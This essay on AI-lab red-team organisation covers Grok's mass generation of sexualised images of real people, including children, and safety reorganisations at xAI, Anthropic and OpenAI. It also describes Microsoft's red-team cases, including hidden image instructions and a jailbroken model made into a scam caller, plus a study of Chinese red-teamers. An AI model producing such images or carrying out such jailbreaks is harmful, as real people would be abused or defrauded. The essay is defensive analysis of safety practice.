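| 12 January | Ofcom, Britain's online-safety regulator, opens an investigation |
| 14 January | X announces that Grok will no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing |

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in the feature's first 11 days. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) puts the number of sexualised images of women at 1.8 million or more. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month* reports the campaign group's estimate for children as one image every 41 seconds, or about 23,000 in total. The group found 101 such images in a sample, so if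 the sample was random, the true number is probably between about 19,000 and 28,000.

xAI's framework at the launch covered two kinds of risk, malicious use and loss of control. xAI (2025) defined the worst malicious use as an event involving weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism that caused more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The company updated the framework the day after the launch to meet California's new law, but kept the same two kinds of risk. As a condition for release, the updated version (xAI, 2025) says a model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It sets no such limit for sexual images, and the filters it describes are for weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorism.

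The framework does include a general rule that Grok should decline clearly criminal requests that risk severe harm to others, which presumably covers requests for sexual images of children. But a rule that broad is of little use unless someone tests whether the image tool follows it.

Two of the rival explanations, that the harm took months to appear and that it was hard to measure, are easy to reject here. A single picture was enough to show the harm. Computer Weekly describes a study in which the research group AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok around the new year and found that 53% of the images showed people in minimal clothing. Outsiders could do this with public posts, and xAI's framework presents the company's own monitoring of Grok on X as one of its safeguards.

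Weak policy explains more. The public defence, quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), was that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal in the country concerned, though hostile prompts might occasionally get round this. Legality is a low standard, because a humiliating picture of a real person in a bikini may be legal in many places. The defence also misdescribes the problem, since users were typing plain requests rather than jailbreaks. Grok's images of children show that it didn't reliably meet even the legal standard.

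Commercial pressure is also a plausible cause. X's first restriction kept the feature available to people who paid, and 16 days passed between the launch and the announced ban on these edits. Even then, according to reports cited by Taylor Wessing, people in Britain, France and Belgium could still generate pictures of real people in swimwear on 15 January. X may also have weak moderation more generally. In October Ofcom warned X that the regulator still had serious concerns about how the company removes illegal hate and terrorist content, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

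A frontier-safety framework that left out sexual images does not by itself explain the gap. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks leave them out too, but those companies test for sexual content and child exploitation separately, as part of their content work. A narrow framework does little damage if another team covers what it excludes. xAI does not appear to have published any account of who tested the image feature or what they found, so it is unclear whether the company had no such team or had one and ignored it. Neither would be a case of two teams each assuming that the other was responsible for the testing.

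The episode has not changed the list of risks much. xAI's June 2026 framework allows the company to identify further risks and mentions fundamental rights, but its four main categories still don't include sexual images. They do include harmful manipulation, as the EU code requires, although it had caused xAI no comparable scandal.

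## Separate teams, joint teams and the reorganisations of 2026

If neither of two teams covers a harm, an obvious remedy is to merge them. Microsoft already has a single red team for security flaws and harmful content. Anthropic and OpenAI have more complicated arrangements, and both changed them in 2026.

### The Anthropic Institute

In March 2026 Anthropic set up the Anthropic Institute to study how powerful AI will affect society and to tell the public what it learns. The institute, led by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, combines three existing research teams. The Frontier Red Team looks for the limits of what models can do, Societal Impacts studies how people use AI, and Economic Research tracks AI's effects on jobs and the wider economy.

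The new arrangement puts researchers who test models for extreme abilities together with researchers who study everyday use. This could help with manipulation, which neither group can measure well alone. If the Frontier Red Team found that a model could win a stranger's trust over several weeks, Societal Impacts could look for signs that this was already happening in real conversations. Anthropic did not announce such a project. The new work it described was on forecasting AI progress and on how powerful AI will interact with the legal system.

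The Safeguards team, which enforces the usage policy and works on both weapons and content harms, is not among the three. So the main division at Anthropic seems to be between research and enforcement, more than between national security and content. This division has its own drawback, because a discovery at the institute protects nobody until Safeguards or the people who train Claude act on it.

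### Two accounts of OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations in July 2026. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety, according to a Wired report relayed in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head. It was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety staff under a research leader.

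The merger brought safety staff closer to the people who build the models. It probably did less to bring the two kinds of testing together, because they already overlapped in Heidecke's job. His work had covered both the Preparedness evaluations and rule-based rewards, which score a model's answers against written rules during training.

TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) describes an August Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI called the change streamlining. Senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks, and nobody appears to have lost a job. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness since February, moved to studying the implications of self-improving AI.

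OpenAI disputed this on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told TNW. The company said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, whom it called its head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

The Financial Times and OpenAI both describe an arrangement in which different people are responsible for different dangers. They disagree about whether those people still form a team, and OpenAI's statement does not mention a head of Preparedness between them and Jain. If the Financial Times is right, OpenAI has split its national-security testing by subject, having already separated it from content testing. Someone would then have to notice when a cyber test produces evidence about autonomy, as one did in the Hugging Face break-in. Under OpenAI's account, that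 job would presumably fall to Jain.

Under the old structure, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and leadership decided whether a model had reached a critical level. TNW overstated the old team's power when it argued that a named team used to make this decision and that nobody outside OpenAI knows who makes it now. TNW also acknowledged that the process still worked in August, when OpenAI slowed its work on Astra. But one success soon after a reorganisation is limited evidence, since some of the people and tests involved may have come from the old structure.

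Neither account mentions content-harm testing. OpenAI evidently kept doing it, because the September system card for GPT-6 Astra contains both kinds of results.

Turnover among leaders may matter more than how the teams are organised. Aleksander Mądry, the first head of Preparedness, moved to other work. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, also left the role, and Scandinaro held it for about five months. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* lists other departures in the summer of 2026, including the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams. One of Axios' sources described the wider executive departures as an overdue removal of weak leaders. Even if so, a new head of testing has to learn which results earlier heads distrusted and why, which a system card won't always explain.

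### One red team at Microsoft

Microsoft founded its AI red team in 2018, at first to look for security flaws and attacks on machine-learning models. In January 2025 the team described its later work in *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. The team now tests for both security flaws and what Microsoft calls responsible-AI harms, such as bias and dangerous advice.

The paper's case studies show how wide that remit is. In one, the team hid instructions in an image to get a model to produce dangerous content. In others, it examined how a chatbot responded to a user in distress, checked an image generator for gender stereotypes, and found an ordinary software flaw in an application that processes video.

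The most interesting case for joint testing is an automated scam caller, which the team built by combining a jailbroken language model with speech-to-text and text-to-speech software. Only someone who connected the parts could see how convincing the finished scam would be. A content tester might have stopped once the model agreed to write the script, and a security tester might have found no flaw in the speech software.

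Microsoft's example may not transfer well to a lab that develops frontier models, because most of the team's exercises tested products and features rather than models alone. The team also found that automated graders are less reliable in specialised areas such as medicine, cybersecurity and CBRN weapons, so it still needs experts for those. The paper is the team's account of its own work and does not compare joint teams with separate ones.

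Google and Meta have published less about who does their testing, and their clearest documents are older. In its December 2023 report on the first Gemini models, Google described "assurance evaluations", in which a group outside the development team tested each model with prompts the developers had not seen. These evaluations covered both Google's content policies and dangerous capabilities, including biological hazards, persuasion and cybersecurity. Meta's July 2024 paper on Llama 3 describes a red team that combined cybersecurity experts with specialists in harmful content, including some who knew particular countries. Meta ran separate uplift studies for hacking and for chemical and biological weapons.

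Both companies therefore had a mixed arrangement. Google's is the more useful model because its testers were independent of the developers but not divided by type of harm.

### Depth and secrecy

The simplest reason for separate teams is that they let specialists stay on their own subject. A biologist on a general red team may spend much of the year on other people's subjects, while one on a specialist team can improve a test over several models and remember which results turned out to be misleading. This is a good reason for separating teams that do slow, difficult work such as building Zero Energy.

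A joint team can borrow specialists for each project. That suits a company with many products, which may need a psychologist one month and a lawyer the next. It is less suitable for a lab that tests every new model for the same few catastrophic dangers, since the lab would keep paying new people to learn what the last ones knew. Such a lab could build lasting expertise without a separate department by putting a permanent biology group inside a larger red team.

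Secrecy gives a lab another reason to keep the biologists apart. Suppose each person who has access to a dangerous test has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. With 10 people, the chance of at least one leak is

$$1-0.99^{10} \approx 0.10,$$

and with 100 people it is about 0.63. A small team is much safer, even if everyone in it is no more careful than anyone else.

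However, a lab can restrict access to a file without reorganising its staff, as the nuclear classifier project showed. Recognising dangerous results is a harder problem. A content tester may not know enough about viruses to see that an answer is dangerous, and the people who do know may not be free to explain why. Separate teams therefore need a way for testers to refer suspicious results to those specialists without the specialists having to reveal secrets.

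### Launch pressure

Defenders of separate teams also value independence. They argue that content testers work to the product timetable, while a frontier-safety team with its own head and a published threshold has a better chance of resisting company pressure to hurry.

This is a strong argument for separating testers from the people who launch products, but a weaker one for separating testers from each other. If a lab gives the biologists independence and leaves the content testers with the product staff, the content testers are more exposed than before. A single independent department, like the group Google described in 2023, could protect both.

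Separation also hasn't guaranteed independence on the national-security side. In October 2026 David Robinson, who had recently resigned from OpenAI, published an essay in The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports that Robinson had helped to draft the Preparedness Framework and had overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier-model launches. He wrote that the company took less care than he thought necessary because it was sprinting from one launch to the next. He also criticised its reliance on "iterative deployment", releasing a system and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge, and wanted safeguards more like those of nuclear power and aviation.

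OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. The slowdown in August supports that reply, but the complaint was about OpenAI's usual pace, and a company can pause for one alarming model and still rush the others.

Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, most of them while it had an undisputed Preparedness team. His experience suggests that launch pressure reached staff who worked on catastrophic risk even under the older arrangement. Colleagues may have seen things differently, but he oversaw the reports that combined test results before a launch, so he was in a good position to judge. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he blamed the company's culture rather than a missing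 rule. If he is right, merging or separating the teams will do little to fix the problem.

### What 17 testers said about their employers

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, looked at similar pressures in a very different setting. They interviewed 17 people in China who red-teamed generative AI or did closely related work for technology companies, outside testing firms, universities or government projects. They recruited participants through social media and professional networks, then asked them to suggest colleagues. The first two interviews helped refine the questions, and the other 15 lasted 46 minutes on average. The researchers sorted the answers into 266 codes and looked for common themes.

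Testing usually came late. Eleven participants said it began only after developers had built the software, and in four cases it came just before public release. Fixing a serious problem at that stage is expensive and causes delay, so managers have a reason not to want testers to find one. On the fifth day of one exercise, a tester's boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later.

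Another tester described getting into weather software through a back door and pausing the sensors that supplied data to its AI system. The team also produced fake reports of weather disasters. Managers at first thought these might be useful for social media promotion, but later became furious and ordered the attacks to stop. The tester said the flaw was in the architecture and the defenders could not fix it.

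Some employers asked for little more than legal compliance. One expert received a list of four to five thousand sensitive words and wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat them. At a social media company, four testers each monitored a separate set of keywords, and their discussions did not go beyond the lists. An engineer at an online shopping company said the company aimed to be the second-least compliant in its industry, because regulators would go after the worst offender first.

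Red-teamers were often junior and outnumbered. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Most of the companies offered no formal psychological support to people who looked at disturbing material all day. At one company, managers gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women, whom they considered less likely to quit.

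The study can't show that these problems are common, even in China. The sample is small, the participants were 26 years old on average, and more than half had less than a year's experience. The researchers also left out people whose work did not concern harm to users, so the findings apply more to content testing and product security than to a team like Preparedness. They did not compare companies that have joint teams with companies that have separate ones. But the participants said that a finding costs the company more the later it arrives, and this cause of failure doesn't depend on the type of harm.

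Ren and colleagues recommend red-teaming throughout development for this reason. But one researcher they interviewed said that red-teamers who know how a model was trained tend to look for faults suggested by that training, which makes their attacks predictable. This is a difficulty for the recommendation, because testers who work with the developers from the beginning will know a great deal about the training.

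OpenAI's experience with Astra points the other way, since its own testers found new jailbreaks after outside firms had found no serious ones. Inside knowledge probably helps a tester defeat a particular defence but makes it harder to think of an unexpected attack. A lab can get some of both benefits by giving outsiders deep access, as Anthropic did with the British and American institutes. It could also move testers between projects before they get too used to one.

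### Testing the whole system

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that AI companies have adopted only a small part of the original idea of red teaming. In military planning, a red team questions the plan itself and the assumptions behind it. After the September 11 attacks and intelligence failures in Iraq, the US Army trained officers at Fort Leavenworth to challenge the accepted view. AI red-teamers, by contrast, usually receive a finished model and try to make it say something bad.

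Majumdar and colleagues would keep that work and call it micro-level red-teaming. They would add macro-level red-teaming, which examines the whole system at seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the red team asks whether the problem needs AI at all, who might suffer if the product succeeds, and what the system must never do. During design, it looks at how the parts might interact, whether users might rely on the system too much, and whether the planned oversight would work. Someone then has to track each finding, rank it, fix the fault and check that the fix hasn't caused a new one.

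They think this takes a mixed team. Engineers are best placed to find weaknesses in the model. Policy experts can spot conflicts with regulations, and specialists in the relevant field can judge what would happen in real use. A company doesn't have to fix everything the team finds, but it should at least know about the risks before launch.

The proposal fits several of the recent failures better than model testing does. At OpenAI, the police-referral rule in the Tumbler Ridge case and the sandbox in the Hugging Face case were parts of the system, not the model. A red team working on Grok at the inception stage could have asked why anyone should be able to publicly edit a stranger's photograph.

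But these examples were chosen with hindsight, and Majumdar and colleagues offer a framework but don't test whether mixed teams find more. Asking good questions at inception also achieves little if managers don't want to hear the answers. The proposal seems less useful for finding out whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen. Answering that takes long, expert work on the model alone, which a team responsible for all seven stages could easily neglect. A lab probably needs to pay for system red-teaming as well as its specialists.

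### Shared attacks and a single list of harms

Joint teams have an obvious advantage with jailbreaks that work on several subjects. Suppose the weapons testers and the content testers each have a 30% chance of finding a particular universal jailbreak before a launch. If they work independently and never talk, the weapons testers have a 30% chance of knowing about it. If they share everything, the chance that both teams know rises to

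$$1-0.7^2 = 0.51.$$

The gain comes from sharing attacks, though, and two separate teams can do that through a common database, which can include attacks written by models such as GPT-Red. The database would have to leave out dangerous answers, but another tester can often use a jailbreak without seeing the answers it produced. Merging the teams still has a modest benefit, because people who already talk to each other are more likely to share.

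A joint team should also leave fewer harms unassigned, because a single head can't assume that persuasion, for example, is another team's job. But a team can still do poor work on a harm assigned to it, as the Tumbler Ridge case showed.

In a merged team, investigations into every kind of harm also compete for the same staff. Suppose the team has time for one of two investigations. The first concerns a weakness with a 1-in-100,000 chance of contributing to an attack that kills 10,000 people, so the expected toll is 0.1 deaths. The second concerns a fault in how the model responds to people in crisis, which will probably contribute to one death. The second should come first if the team ranks investigations by expected deaths, but it might never reach the top of the list if the team ranks them by the worst possible outcome, because there would always be another possible catastrophe to study.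 Having separate teams avoids this competition by reserving a fixed share of the staff for each kind of harm, though the lab still has to decide how large each share should be.

A lab that keeps two teams can get much of the benefit of a merger by maintaining a single list of harms with a named person responsible for each. Before every launch, that person would have to report what the tests had found, or that nobody had run any. The head of safety is a natural choice to maintain the list, since settling who is responsible for a disputed harm takes authority over both teams. The list would also give the next head a record of what each team had agreed to test, which would be useful at OpenAI, where that job changed hands in July.
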